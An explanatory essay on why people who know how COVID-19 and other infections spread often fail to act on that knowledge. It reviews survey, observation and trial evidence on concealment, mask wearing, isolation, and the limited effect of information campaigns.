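# Why People Know How a Disease Spreads and Still Do Not Act on It

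## What does it mean to know how a disease spreads and fail to act on it?

The know-do gap is the difference between what someone can be shown to know and what they do. Infectious disease gives clear examples, because the knowledge is fairly simple and most people have heard the related advice. Suppose Petra, a biology teacher, has taught her class that COVID-19 spreads through the air people breathe out, and that this air collects in closed rooms. One Saturday she wakes with a cough, and that evening she goes to a birthday party where forty people stand talking in a small flat with the windows shut. If another guest asked her how the disease spreads, she could explain it well.

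People infected with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, release it in small particles when they breathe, talk, cough or sneeze. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2025), says that others are more likely to catch it when they are near an infected person or share a closed space with one. They can also catch it by touching a contaminated surface and then their eyes, nose or mouth. Keeping a little distance is not always enough, because particles can hang in badly ventilated air and travel farther than normal talking distance, according to an older WHO page, *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021). Symptoms usually begin three to six days after exposure, and people can infect others before they have any. Laboratory data from the first two years of the pandemic suggested that people are most infectious from about two days before symptoms until early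 in the illness.

WHO therefore advises anyone with symptoms or a positive test to stay at home, wear a well-fitting mask if they must be near others, and let in fresh air. In *Preventing Spread of Respiratory Viruses When You're Sick*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises staying at home until symptoms have been improving for 24 hours without fever, then taking extra care for five more days. Staying at home once a cough starts cannot prevent earlier spread, which is one reason to air rooms even when everyone feels well.

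Petra is invented, but there are real people like her. *The prevalence of feigning and concealment of Covid-19 infections in an international sample* (Boskovic, Puente-López et al., 2024) reports on a survey of 463 people, most of whom spent the pandemic in the Netherlands or Greece. Fifty admitted to having hidden a COVID-19 infection, 19 of them so as not to miss a party or festival. The researchers recruited through their own networks and social media, so the proportion may not hold for any whole country. It may also be too low, since people tend to understate conduct that others would condemn, and 210 of the other 413 said they knew somebody who had hidden an infection.

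When people who work in medicine fail to act against the spread of disease, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. *When and Why People Conceal Infectious Disease* (Merrell, Choi and Ackerman, 2024) surveyed students and health-care employees at a US university who had been ill at some point since March 2020. Of the health-care employees, 61% had hidden an infectious illness at least once. That figure covers acts ranging from covering up symptoms to skipping a compulsory symptom questionnaire, and only five people in the whole survey openly said that the illness they hid was COVID-19. The survey did not test what anyone knew about transmission, but it is hard to believe that most of these employees had never heard that infections pass from person to person.

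### What causal knowledge tells a person

Petra's knowledge is causal, because she knows that doing one thing changes the chance of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a cause as, roughly, something a person could change in order to change its effect. A barometer's reading falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both the reading and the storm. The reading doesn't cause the storm, since nobody can bring one on by pushing the needle down.

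Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why*, a popular account of research on cause and effect, separate the same two things as seeing and doing. They write P(Y | X) for the chance of Y when one sees X, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y when one brings X about. Guests who carry cough sweets are more likely to be infectious than guests who do not, so seeing the sweets is informative. Throwing them away protects nobody. Petra knows something about doing:

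P(a guest falls ill | do(Petra goes)) > P(a guest falls ill | do(Petra stays at home))

In other words, she knows what would happen, or at least what would become more likely, if she acted differently.

Yet the inequality does not recommend anything. Somebody who wanted to make the guests ill could use it just as well as somebody who wanted to protect them. To get from it to "stay at home", Petra must judge how large the difference is in her own case, how bad it would be if a guest fell ill, and what she would lose by missing the party. Put as a rule, she should stay at home if

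Δp × H > C

where Δp is the amount by which her going raises the chance of an infection, H is how bad she counts that infection, and C is the cost to her of staying in. Suppose that Δp is 2%. Then staying at home is the better choice only if she counts an infection as more than fifty times as bad as a missed party. One person may find that obvious, and another, thinking of healthy guests in their twenties, may not. Both can have the same biology in their heads.

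David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no statement about what ought to be done follows from facts alone. In the philosopher Erik Angner's example, a forecast of rain is a reason to carry an umbrella only for someone who wants to stay dry. Miller (2021) made a similar point about governments in *We can't just follow the science*. When the Omicron variant arrived in December 2021, officials in western Europe and the United States had the same evidence, but several western European countries reimposed lockdowns and required proof of vaccination, while the United States did neither. In clinical medicine, too, the size of a treatment's effect does not settle whether to recommend it. According to *Using patient values and preferences to inform the importance of health outcomes*, when members of a guideline panel fully understand the same evidence and still choose differently, the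 cause is often a difference in values.

Angner also describes a case that is hard to classify as either error or choice. In November 2021, eight Swedish professors of medicine and biomedical science argued in a report that the government should have made masks compulsory in all indoor settings outside the home. A journalist noticed that they wore none at the press conference where they released it. They knew the evidence on masks. Perhaps they judged that room to be safe, found masks a nuisance when speaking, or did not think about it at all.

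### Four links between a fact and an act

These possibilities are easier to keep apart if one treats the way from knowledge to conduct as a chain with four links. In Petra's case they are:

1. The general fact: infected people breathe out virus, which builds up in closed rooms. This link breaks if she has never learned the fact, or can recite it without being able to use it.
2. The estimate for her own case: her cough may be COVID-19, and at this party it could reach other people. This link breaks if she wrongly puts the cough down to hay fever or assumes that the other guests are all immune.
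3. The intention: she decides to stay at home. This link breaks if she judges the risk correctly and wants to go anyway.
4. The action: she stays at home. This link breaks if she has made up her mind to stay in and then goes because a friend rings the doorbell.

A person's values and the drawbacks of acting affect whether the estimate leads to an intention, so a person can get the first two links right and still go to the party. The later links resemble the theory of planned behaviour, a standard model in psychology. *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* describes this theory, in which intention is the nearest predictor of behaviour and depends on the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they perceive, and how easy they think the act would be. In this theory, knowledge about disease can matter only by changing one of those three.

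People's estimate of the risk to others may also change between planning ahead and being ill. Merrell and colleagues asked both healthy and sick people whether they would hide an illness. Healthy people, who had to imagine being ill, said they would be less likely to hide a harmful infection than a mild one. People who were already ill were likely to hide it however harmful it was. A person can therefore have sound general views about staying at home and still apply them poorly when they have a cough and an invitation.

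The chain also helps distinguish two gaps that people often confuse. The know-do gap spans the whole chain, from what a person knows to what they do. The intention-behaviour gap covers only the last step, from what a person sincerely plans to do to what they then do. If Petra never meant to stay at home, she shows only the know-do gap. If she meant to stay at home but gave in when the doorbell rang, she shows both. A guest who promised his doctor to stay at home without knowing why, and then came anyway, shows only the intention-behaviour gap.

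Researchers have a simple measure for the intention-behaviour gap. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, describe one approach that sorts people into four groups, according to whether they intended an act and whether they did it. The gap is then

people who intended to act and did not ÷ all people who intended to act

An earlier analysis put this at 46% for physical activity. The know-do gap is harder to pin down, partly because the term was first applied to institutions. *Integrated knowledge translation (iKT) in preclinical research* still uses it for the gap between research findings and what policy and practice apply. Applying it to an individual requires evidence of what they know as well as a record of what they did. The definition does not mention minds or feelings, so it can apply to an AI system as well as to a person.

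The definition does not imply a fault, although the word "gap" suggests one. Petra may have misjudged her cough, or she may have acted against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. She may also have sensibly decided that a small risk was worth taking, or decided this selfishly, since most of the risk fell on other people. Someone watching her could not tell which of these had happened.

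### How researchers put numbers on it

Research on these questions relies on a handful of measures, and some are easy to misread.

In the survey by Merrell and colleagues, 428 of 505 students (85%) had hidden an illness, compared with 243 of 399 health-care employees (61%). The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points, so the students' rate was 24 percentage points higher. Relative to the employees' rate, it was about 39% higher, not 24%.

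The same two groups can also be compared with an odds ratio. The odds of an act are the number of people who did it divided by the number who did not. For the students that is 428 ÷ 77, or about 5.6; for the employees it is 243 ÷ 156, or about 1.6. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, about 3.6. Students were 1.4 times as likely as employees to hide an illness, but readers often take the odds ratio to mean they were 3.6 times as likely. The two figures are close only for rare events. Odds ratios are common because the usual statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes produces them.

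The correlation r measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between how strongly people intended to exercise and how much they did. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 people with above-average intentions also exercise more than average, compared with 50 by chance. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, here about 17%. The correlation alone does not show that strengthening people's intentions would make them exercise more. It also describes a group, so it does not follow, as Jekauc and colleagues stress, that a given person exercises more in the weeks when their own intention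 is stronger.

When two groups differ on a scale such as age or a questionnaire score, researchers often report the standardised difference, d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. This makes results on different scales comparable. In the survey by Boskovic and colleagues, people who had had COVID-19 were on average 27.95 years old and the others 33.78. The difference is 5.83 years and the spread is about 12.1 years, so d is 0.48. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* follows the convention that 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. These labels are only a rule of thumb, and a small d may matter a great deal for something that affects millions of people.

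A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether changing one thing changes another. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, treat the groups differently and compare the results. The groups then differ only by chance in anything else that might affect the outcome. Merrell and colleagues ran such an experiment online with 946 people, who each imagined being ill around others. The researchers randomly varied how severe the illness was and how easily it spread. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who imagined mild symptoms rated their likelihood of hiding the illness at 3.69 on average, and those who imagined very severe symptoms at 3.09, a d of about 0.3. How easily the illness spread made no clear difference overall. Because assignment was random, the researchers could attribute the difference in answers to the severity of the symptoms, though only for what people said they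 would do in an imagined illness.

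## How large is the gap between knowing and doing?

Most estimates of the know-do gap during the pandemic come from questionnaires on knowledge, attitudes and practices (KAP surveys). *Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices of the General Population in Yemen Regarding COVID-19* (Anaam, 2023) reports a typical result from an online survey in September and October 2021. Of the respondents, 93.4% knew that avoiding crowded places helps to prevent infection, but only 23.1% said they had avoided them during the pandemic, a gap of 70 percentage points.

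That difference is partly due to the questions. One was about a general rule and the other about some eighteen months of conduct, so a person who avoided nearly every crowd but went to one wedding counts as having failed to act. The mask question was an easier test because it covered only recent days, yet just 23.8% said they had worn one. Many people in Yemen evidently knew what to do and did not do it, but the 70-point difference may not accurately measure how many.

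### Why KAP surveys mislead

The people who answer these surveys are often volunteers. *Knowledge, attitude and practice of the Sudanese people towards COVID-19* (Mohamed, Elhassan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 987 replies to a questionnaire sent out through Facebook, WhatsApp and similar channels in April 2020. That method misses anyone who is not online, and people who answer 29 questions about a virus probably care about it more than people who don't.

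Scores from different surveys are also hard to compare because the questions differ. The Sudanese survey had 18 knowledge questions, while *Public Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Related to COVID-19 in Iran* (Abbasi-Kangevari, Kolahi and colleagues, 2021) used a 30-point scale, on which 12,332 people averaged 23.2. The same average on another survey's questions could reflect more or less knowledge. People can also often score well by recognising true statements, which is easier than working out what those statements imply for a party in a small flat.

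Results vary widely. *Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to SARS-CoV-2 prevention in Kenya* (Cebula, Ying and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 84 studies from 45 countries in which between 27% and 97% of people followed the accepted precautions. In a review of health-care workers, who knew the precautions, the range was 30% to 90%. One Ethiopian study found that people who knew more also did more, and one Kenyan study found the reverse.

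Their own survey covered 399 people aged 14 to 55 in western Kenya who were at raised risk of HIV. It found that 96.2% knew coughs and sneezes can spread COVID-19, and 88.5% said they had used a face mask as a precaution in the past month. But only 47.1% thought people in their community often or always wore masks in public. These answers could both be accurate, since wearing a mask once in the past month was enough to count as using one. Respondents may also have been franker about their neighbours than about themselves.

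KAP surveys can also show whether people who know more do more. Leonard, O'Connor and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological and psychosocial determinants of COVID related face covering behaviours*, pooled five studies of COVID-19 knowledge and mask wearing and found an average correlation of r = 0.314. (The abstract gives 0.341, but only 0.314 fits the reported range of uncertainty, so the last two digits were probably swapped.) Under the same bell-curve assumption as for exercise, about 60 of every 100 people with above-average knowledge also wear masks more than average.

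The results behind this average vary widely. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.06 to 0.53, or from almost no relationship to a strong one. The statistic I², which estimates how much of the variation among studies reflects real differences rather than chance, rounds to 100%. In a study from Wuhan, the correlation was 0.738. In one from Malaysia, the two groups that the researchers compared differed by only 0.3 points in average knowledge, a d of about 0.2.

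Two further problems distort the correlation in opposite directions. The same people answer the knowledge questions and report their own mask wearing, so those who want to make a good impression may take care over the questions and then exaggerate how often they wear masks, which raises the correlation. Where nearly everyone knows the basic facts, knowledge hardly varies, which lowers it. All five studies also surveyed people at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether knowledge led people to wear masks. Testing that requires randomised trials that give people information.

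### Asking people and watching them

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to report the behaviour they think others approve of. *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya* (Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues, 2021) measured how far it can distort a survey by asking people about their mask use and then observing it. The study took place in Ugunja, in western Kenya, on a trade route near the Ugandan border. Kenyan law had required masks in public since April 2020, with harsh fines.

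Between June and early September 2020, interviewers phoned randomly chosen residents and asked the 1,960 who had been to a public place in the past week whether they wore a mask there. Their answers covered 6,225 outings. In late August and September, observers watched 71 randomly chosen villages and ten weekly markets for three hours a day. They recorded whether each of 9,533 people had a mask over the mouth and nose, a mask visible somewhere else, or no visible mask.

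| Phone interviews (share of outings) | | Direct observation (share of people) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wore a mask | 75.9% | Wore a mask correctly | 4.7% |
| Sometimes wore a mask | 11.7% | Had a mask visible | 5.7% |
| Never wore a mask | 12.4% | Had no mask visible | 89.6% |

So about 12% admitted to going without a mask, while 90% of the people whom the observers saw had none.

The two groups were different people. Women accounted for 68% of the outings described by phone, but most of the people in the villages and markets were men. Some passers-by may also have come from elsewhere or had a mask in a pocket. None of this could explain much of the gap, which was at least 63 percentage points for both sexes, every age group and every type of place.

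It is less clear how much of the 90% is a know-do gap, because the researchers did not report what people knew about transmission. About 61% of the people they watched were alone, and many were presumably outdoors, where the virus disperses, so someone who understood how it spreads could have broken the law without endangering anyone. But people who were socialising hardly did better, with 3.6% wearing a mask correctly. The figure was 15.2% on public transport, perhaps because passengers saw a greater risk of infection or a fine there.

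### Hiding one answer among several

Observers cannot follow a whole population around. In *Unmasking the truth*, Grépin, Mueller and colleagues (2023) surveyed people by phone in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh, all of which required masks at the time. They tried to get franker answers with a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing to the interviewer that they have done it.

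In March and April 2021 the researchers randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group heard a list of four harmless activities: calling a friend or relative, listening to the radio, travelling by car or motorcycle, and sending someone mobile money. The other group heard the same list with a fifth item, "didn't wear a mask when in public". Everyone then said how many of these things they had done in the past seven days, but not which ones. An interviewer who heard "three" from someone in the second group could not tell whether the mask item was among them.

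Because chance decided who heard which list, the harmless activities should add up to about the same average in both groups. Any remaining difference comes from the mask item:

share who went without a mask = average count with the mask item − average count without it

If the averages were 2.92 and 2.40, for example, the share would be their difference, 0.52, or 52%. The estimate for Kenya was also 52%, but only 14% there acknowledged going without a mask when interviewers asked directly. The direct answers were lower than the list estimate by about 30 percentage points in Nigeria and 24 in Bangladesh.

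Dishonesty does not explain all of this difference. In the direct question, Grépin and colleagues counted people who wore a mask "most of the time" as complying, but on the list a single unmasked outing counted as not complying. An honest person could therefore count as complying on one measure but not the other. When the researchers accepted only "all of the time" as compliance, the difference shrank considerably. The Bangladeshi estimate is also shaky, because 30% to 40% of people there reported having done nothing on the list. People with no harmless activities to report have little cover for admitting an unmasked trip.

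When asked directly, women were more likely than men to say they wore masks, by about 5 percentage points in Kenya and 8 in Nigeria. The list experiment showed no clear difference between the sexes, and the researchers suggest that some groups may distort their answers more than others. That could well be true, but the evidence is thin, because the margin of error on the list comparison between Kenyan men and women was about 21 points either way, far too wide to detect a difference of 5.

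The Kenyan figure of 52% is much lower than the 90% in Ugunja, even though a single lapse in a week was enough to count. The phone sample was half urban and the calls came some months later, so actual mask wearing may have differed. Some people may also have hidden lapses even with the list to protect them.

### Coughs and staying at home in the UK

The most detailed figures on Petra's problem, whether to stay at home with a cough, come from a British project called CORSAIR. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 waves of an online survey between March 2020 and January 2021. Polling companies selected about 2,000 participants for each wave to match the population by age, sex and region.

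The study covers 45,957 people. The original count of 53,880 appears in King's College London's *Support needed to adhere to Test, Trace and Isolate* (2021). According to the journal's correction notice, *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (2022), an error in the participants' identification numbers had prevented the researchers from recognising everyone who took part more than once. The correction did not change the main findings.

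Only 51.5% of participants identified the main symptoms of COVID-19. The test was fairly strict, since they could choose at most five symptoms from a list and had to include cough, fever, and loss of smell or taste. It also measured the second link between knowing and acting, people's estimate of their own case, rather than knowledge of how the virus spreads.

To measure intentions, the researchers asked people without symptoms to imagine developing some the next morning and to say what would make them leave home. About 70% said that nothing would. Among people who had had a main symptom in the past week and had not since tested negative, only 20.2% said they had not left home since the symptoms began. This measure was too strict, because it counted people who went out after the ten-day isolation period as not having isolated. From late October 2020 the survey also asked when people had first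 gone out, and by that measure 42.5% (515 of 1,213) had isolated fully.

Subtracting 42.5% from 70% does not give a reliable measure of the intention-behaviour gap, because the two figures describe different people. In the researchers' tables, people with symptoms were on average about 38 years old, compared with about 48 for participants generally, and 53% of them lived with a dependent child, compared with 31%. Some of the difference may reflect who had symptoms, and some may reflect how easy it is to promise good behaviour while healthy, as Merrell and colleagues found in their American survey.

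When asked why they had gone out, 21.5% mentioned groceries or a pharmacy, 15.8% mentioned work, 14.5% said the symptoms were only mild, and 11.3% mentioned meeting friends or family. According to King's College London, Louise Smith, who led the study, said that people may not be able to comply even when they want to.

### How 43% and 86% can both be right

The UK's Office for National Statistics published a figure twice as high. In February 2021, 86% of people who had tested positive said they had followed the isolation rules throughout.

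| | Smith and colleagues | Office for National Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,213 people with recent main symptoms and no negative test since | 2,552 adults in England who had tested positive |
| When | October 2020 to January 2021 | February 2021 |
| How | Online survey | Phone interview at the end of isolation |
| What counted as failure | Leaving home for any reason within ten days | Leaving home except for a test, or having a visitor other than a carer |
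| Full adherence | 42.5% | 86% |

The definitions explain little of the difference. Both studies counted a single trip to the shops as a failure, and the official one also counted having visitors as a failure. Smith and colleagues counted some permitted trips as failures, but only 15.0% gave a medical need other than COVID-19 as a reason for going out.

The two surveys differ mainly in who answered them. People had to get a test to enter the official survey, and in the CORSAIR data only 18.0% of those with symptoms had asked for one. Many of the rest thought their symptoms had another cause, and 10.0% said they were worried about how colleagues or employers would react to a positive result. People who could not or would not stay at home had good reason to avoid testing. Suppose 20 of every 100 people with symptoms seek a test and 86% of those isolate. If 32% of the other 80 also isolate,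 the overall rate is about 42.5%, so the two figures are compatible.

A positive result also gives people a firm answer about their own case, and in England it brought a legal duty to isolate. Among people with symptoms who later tested positive, 86% said they had followed the rules while waiting for the result. In the 24 hours after the result, 98% of all respondents said they had. Half of those with symptoms waited no more than a day, so the lower figure is not obviously due to having longer to break the rules.

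Even so, the official figure is probably too high. Only 19% of the people whom the interviewers tried to reach took part, and those who had gone out had to admit to breaking the law. *Compliance with self-isolation of those who tested positive for SARS-CoV-2* (UK Health Security Agency, 2023) describes a partial check on their honesty. Contact tracers phoned infected people on days 4, 7 and 10, and some of those people had given a landline number, which they could answer only at home. In March 2021 the calls succeeded on all three days for about 80% of infected people, and for slightly more of those with landlines. If many people with mobile phones had been out while claiming to be at home, the landline rate should have been clearly lower. However, someone else may have answered the landline, and people could have gone out between calls.

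Strict scoring, by contrast, makes people look more dangerous than they were. *Engagement with daily testing instead of self-isolating in contacts of confirmed cases* points out that "full adherence" excludes people who committed a single minor breach of negligible risk. In August 2020, according to the UK Health Security Agency, only 59% of people isolating after contact with a case had followed all the rules, but 91% had met nobody from outside their household. Many of the others had only gone for a walk or done something similar. The official adherence rate among people who had tested positive also changed over time, falling to 75% by November 2021, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Coronavirus and self-isolation after testing positive in England* (2021).

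### How much of the gap is real

The British data roughly separate people who lacked knowledge from people who had it and did not act on it. Of 1,102 people with symptoms for whom Smith and colleagues give details, 814 did not think COVID-19 was causing their symptoms. Some of them were surely right, but even those who were wrong were not ignoring something they knew about themselves when they went out.

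The other 288 thought they had COVID-19, and 154 of them (53%) still went out within ten days. This is the study's best evidence of a real know-do gap. Among those who thought they had something else, the share who went out was only a little higher, at 61%. If belief about the cause were the only difference between the groups, convincing everyone that they had COVID-19 would have raised the overall isolation rate from 41% to about 47%. Not recognizing the illness therefore seems to account for a small part of the failure to isolate.

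Not knowing the rules mattered even less among people who had tested positive. The Office for National Statistics found that 32% of them misunderstood the requirements or were unsure, yet 83% of those people complied, compared with 87% of those who fully understood. If everyone had fully understood and complied at the 87% rate, overall compliance would have risen by about one percentage point.

The share of people in the UK who broke isolation at least once ranged from one in seven among those with a positive test to one in two among those who believed from their symptoms that they were infected. Both figures rely on self-reports, so the true shares may be higher. They also include people who went out for food because nobody else could fetch it. In Kenya, self-reports were far less accurate than in the British landline check, and they hid most of the failure to wear masks. Neither the interviewers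 nor the observers could tell how many of the people without masks knew that a mask would have protected someone.

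## Does giving people more knowledge change what they do?

The gap between what people know and what they do would be smaller than it looks if surveys overstated how much many people know. Many health campaigns similarly assume that people fail to take precautions because they know too little, and that teaching them will help.

### The case that people know too little

Suppose that the host of Petra's party had learned two rules from posters, to wash his hands and to keep his distance. He put hand gel by the door, wiped the handles and shut the windows because it was cold. He acted on what he knew, but he had never learned that the virus builds up in shared air, which cleaning door handles does not prevent. A survey might still record that he knew how to prevent COVID-19 and then held a party that spread it.

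Official messages encouraged this confusion. In March 2020 WHO told the public on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne, and much early advice was about hands and surfaces. In April 2021 the CDC estimated that a single contact with a contaminated surface had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an infection. Anyone who stopped following the news between those dates would have kept taking the wrong precautions.

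Strict tests also reveal a good deal of ignorance. Alnahar, Alquraan and El-Osta (2026), in *Modelling the Structural Relationships Between COVID-19 Knowledge, Attitudes and Behaviours*, surveyed 1,375 students at a Jordanian university in the first half of 2021. They asked 31 questions about symptoms, treatment and transmission, and took off a point for each wrong answer. Only 18 students (1.3%) reached the top category, and 89% were in the lowest. The scoring was harsh, since a student with 24 right answers and 7 wrong ones would have been in the lowest category. Even so, about a year into the pandemic, everyone in that category got at most 24 of the 31 questions right.

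People can also know what health authorities say without believing it. Someone who doubts the health ministry may still tick "true" next to "the vaccine prevents severe illness" because she knows that is what the ministry says. The survey counts her answer as knowledge, but when she turns down the vaccine she is acting on her doubts.

In both cases, people fail to act because they don't know the general fact or misjudge how it applies to them. If this explains most of the gap between knowledge and action, teaching people should change what they do, and people with expert knowledge should follow expert advice more closely than others.

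### What teaching achieves on average

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) is the broadest test of whether teaching people changes their behaviour. It reviews meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, on all kinds of behaviour from recycling to condom use. It leaves out those with extreme publication bias, which occurs when successful trials are published more often than failures.

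They sorted the influences on behaviour into 16 targets, eight in the individual, such as knowledge and habits, and eight in a person's surroundings, such as help from others. They then collected correlations between these targets and behaviour in ordinary life, along with the effects of programmes that tried to change the targets, measured mostly in trials and laboratory experiments. They converted all the results to odds ratios so that they could average them.

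Even the correlations were weak for some kinds of knowledge. In a meta-analysis of condom use, knowledge about HIV had a correlation of r = 0.06 with using condoms. If both follow a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 people with above-average knowledge would use condoms more than average, compared with 50 by chance. The belief that condoms protect against HIV, which this report counts as causal knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.10.

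Albarracín and colleagues suggest that knowledge tests often have little to do with the behaviour in question. Their example is a test item on whether dirty toilets are a common cause of sexually transmitted disease. Someone could answer it correctly and be no better equipped to decide whether to use condoms.

In a meta-analysis that was unpublished at the time, giving people information about vaccination barely changed whether they got vaccinated. The odds ratio was 1.04, which would raise coverage from 50% to 51% if half the people would have been vaccinated anyway. Correcting misinformation had an odds ratio of 0.94, slightly worse than doing nothing. Programmes that offered transport or opened vaccination sites near people's homes doubled coverage.

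The table gives the average odds ratio for programmes aimed at each target, across all behaviours. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Individual target | Odds ratio | Target in the surroundings | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | Laws and penalties | 0.80 |
| General skills, such as self-control | 1.23 | Trustworthiness of institutions | 1.27 |
| General attitudes, such as a view of recycling | 1.35 | What others approve of | 1.53 |
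| Beliefs | 1.43 | Monitoring and reminders | 1.90 |
| Emotions | 1.60 | What others do | 2.20 |
| Skills for the particular act | 1.99 | Payments and other rewards | 2.47 |
| Attitude to the particular act | 2.09 | Help from other people | 2.53 |
| Habits | 2.65 | Access | 4.89 |

If half of a group would act without any programme, about 53% would act after the average knowledge programme, 73% after the average habit programme and 83% after the average access programme. The review misinterprets an odds ratio of 2 as making the behaviour twice as likely, which is a common mistake.

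Albarracín and colleagues call any odds ratio below 1.44 negligible, which is harsh for a cheap measure against an infectious disease. In a country of ten million adults, a rise from 50% to 52.6% means 260,000 more people taking a precaution, and each of them may protect others.

### Why correlations promise more than trials deliver

Some correlations between knowledge and behaviour were larger than the effect of any programme that taught people something. One reason is that behaviour can produce knowledge. People presumably learn about pensions partly by having one, for example. Financial literacy has a correlation of 0.29 with sensible financial behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.09 when researchers measured literacy first and behaviour afterwards.

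During the pandemic, belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 seems to have led to risky behaviour, and risky behaviour to belief. A meta-analysis of 17 samples found that both effects were small, at about 0.09 on a standardised scale, and neither was clearly larger. Some people may have gone without a mask first and found a theory to justify it later.

People who know more about a disease may protect themselves more because a third factor, such as carefulness, causes both. A careful person reads about a new virus and also wears a mask, but giving a careless person the same article does not make them careful.

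Many programmes may also fail to teach what they set out to teach, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Some schools run lessons to convince pupils that ability grows with effort. Even in the trials where these lessons changed pupils' minds, the average effect on academic performance was close to zero (d = 0.04).

### Is the ranking fair?

The review's averages combine very different behaviours, populations and programmes. This is the main criticism in *Determinants of behavior and their efficacy as targets of behavioral change interventions*, a post in the newsletter Thinking About Behavior that borrows the review's title. Information might work well for a simple act that people do once and badly for one they must repeat every day, and a single average would hide the difference. The post also criticises the review for not formally assessing the quality of the meta-analyses it used.

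The way the review sorts programmes partly supports this complaint. It treats a tax on alcohol, with an odds ratio of 5.92, as a way of reducing access, but lists a tax on pollution under laws and penalties. If it had classified taxes differently, the gap between the strongest and weakest targets in the right-hand columns might have been smaller. The evidence on habits also includes laboratory training to resist food and a treatment for tics, neither of which offers much evidence on how to get people to open a window.

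The low ranking of knowledge is harder to dismiss, because the pattern for individual targets was the same when Albarracín and colleagues looked only at health behaviour. The vaccination figures also compare information with access for a single behaviour, so mixing unlike behaviours cannot explain the difference between the two.

Researchers still rely on knowledge to change behaviour. Albarracin (2025), in *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors*, searched 4,284 papers on behaviour-change experiments and found that knowledge was among the most common targets. One of her measures ranks knowledge near the top, but this reflects popularity more than results, because the measure multiplies each target's odds ratio by its share of the literature. A method with no effect has an odds ratio of 1, so it would still score well if enough papers mentioned it.

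Unlike reviews that rank knowledge last, *Online Interventions for Social Marketing Health Behavior Change Campaigns* (2011) pooled 30 interventions and found that knowledge was both the most common target and the most effective. However, the websites typically combined information with goal setting and skills training, so it is hard to know how much the information contributed.

The evidence on hand washing also suggests that information works better when combined with other measures. *A systematic review of hand hygiene improvement strategies* (2012) found 13 controlled studies. Hand hygiene improved by 17.6% relative to the comparison group in the one study that only raised awareness, and by 61% in the one that only improved the facilities. The three studies that addressed five influences at once had a median improvement of 49.5%. With so few studies, these figures are only a rough guide.

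### Information that did change behaviour

Defenders of teaching can argue that most programmes give people the wrong kind of information. According to *Nuancing “Knowledge” as a Target for Behavior Change Interventions*, knowing about the recommended behaviour is necessary but often not enough, and the usual methods of improving knowledge mainly help people remember information. For example, a pupil who already knows that condoms prevent HIV gains little from remembering it better.

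In *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (2011), Pascaline Dupas tested the effect of teaching a more useful kind of fact in western Kenya. Girls there often had relationships with older men, who were much more likely than teenage boys to have HIV. The national curriculum taught abstinence but did not mention this difference. A visitor gave a single lesson on HIV rates by age and sex in 71 schools chosen at random from 328.

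Over the following year, teenage pregnancies were 28% lower than in schools without the lesson. Dupas used pregnancy as a sign of unprotected sex because it does not depend on pupils' own reports, but it does not measure HIV infection. Pupils reported moving away from older partners and towards protected sex with partners their own age. Training teachers to deliver the national curriculum had no effect on pregnancies.

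The lesson taught pupils something most of them didn't know, and it compared options they had. A girl could act on it by choosing a different boyfriend, whereas following the curriculum meant giving up boyfriends altogether. In terms of the rule from the first section, the lesson raised her estimate of Δp, the extra risk from an older partner, and left her an easy way to avoid it.

For *Messages on COVID-19 Prevention in India …*, Banerjee, Alsan and colleagues (2020) sent 25 million people in West Bengal a text message with a two-and-a-half-minute video. In the video, Abhijit Banerjee, an economist from the state who had won a Nobel Prize the year before, asked viewers to report symptoms to their local health worker. Each version also recommended either distancing or hygiene. People in randomly chosen comparison areas received a message pointing them to government information.

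Reports of symptoms to health workers doubled. The share of people who had travelled outside their village in the previous two days fell from 37% to about 30%, and hand washing on returning home rose from 67.5% to about 72%. Travel and hand washing were self-reported, so social desirability bias may have exaggerated the improvement.

It is less clear that the facts in the video caused the change. Distancing and hygiene improved about as much whether or not the clip mentioned them. People who had not received the message changed about as much as those in the same communities who had. The clip may have worked by getting people to talk, or because viewers trusted the man giving the advice. It also named one thing to do and a person to contact, which general advice about a virus often leaves out.

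People can also follow bad advice because they trust the speaker, and good information can reduce this effect. Wegwarth, Wagner and Gigerenzer (2017), in *Can facts trump unconditional trust?*, interviewed a national sample of 897 Germans about cancer screening. Evidence on what screening achieves halved the influence of a doctor's recommendation that was not based on evidence. The survey recorded what people said, not whether they later went for screening.

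### Attitudes and trust

Some researchers think knowledge works indirectly, by changing attitudes, which then change behaviour. Alnahar and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind to their survey of Jordanian students and found that knowledge predicted attitudes and attitudes predicted behaviour. Students' confidence that they could take preventive measures was the attitude most strongly linked to taking them. Social pressure and trust in the authorities were also clearly linked to preventive behaviour.

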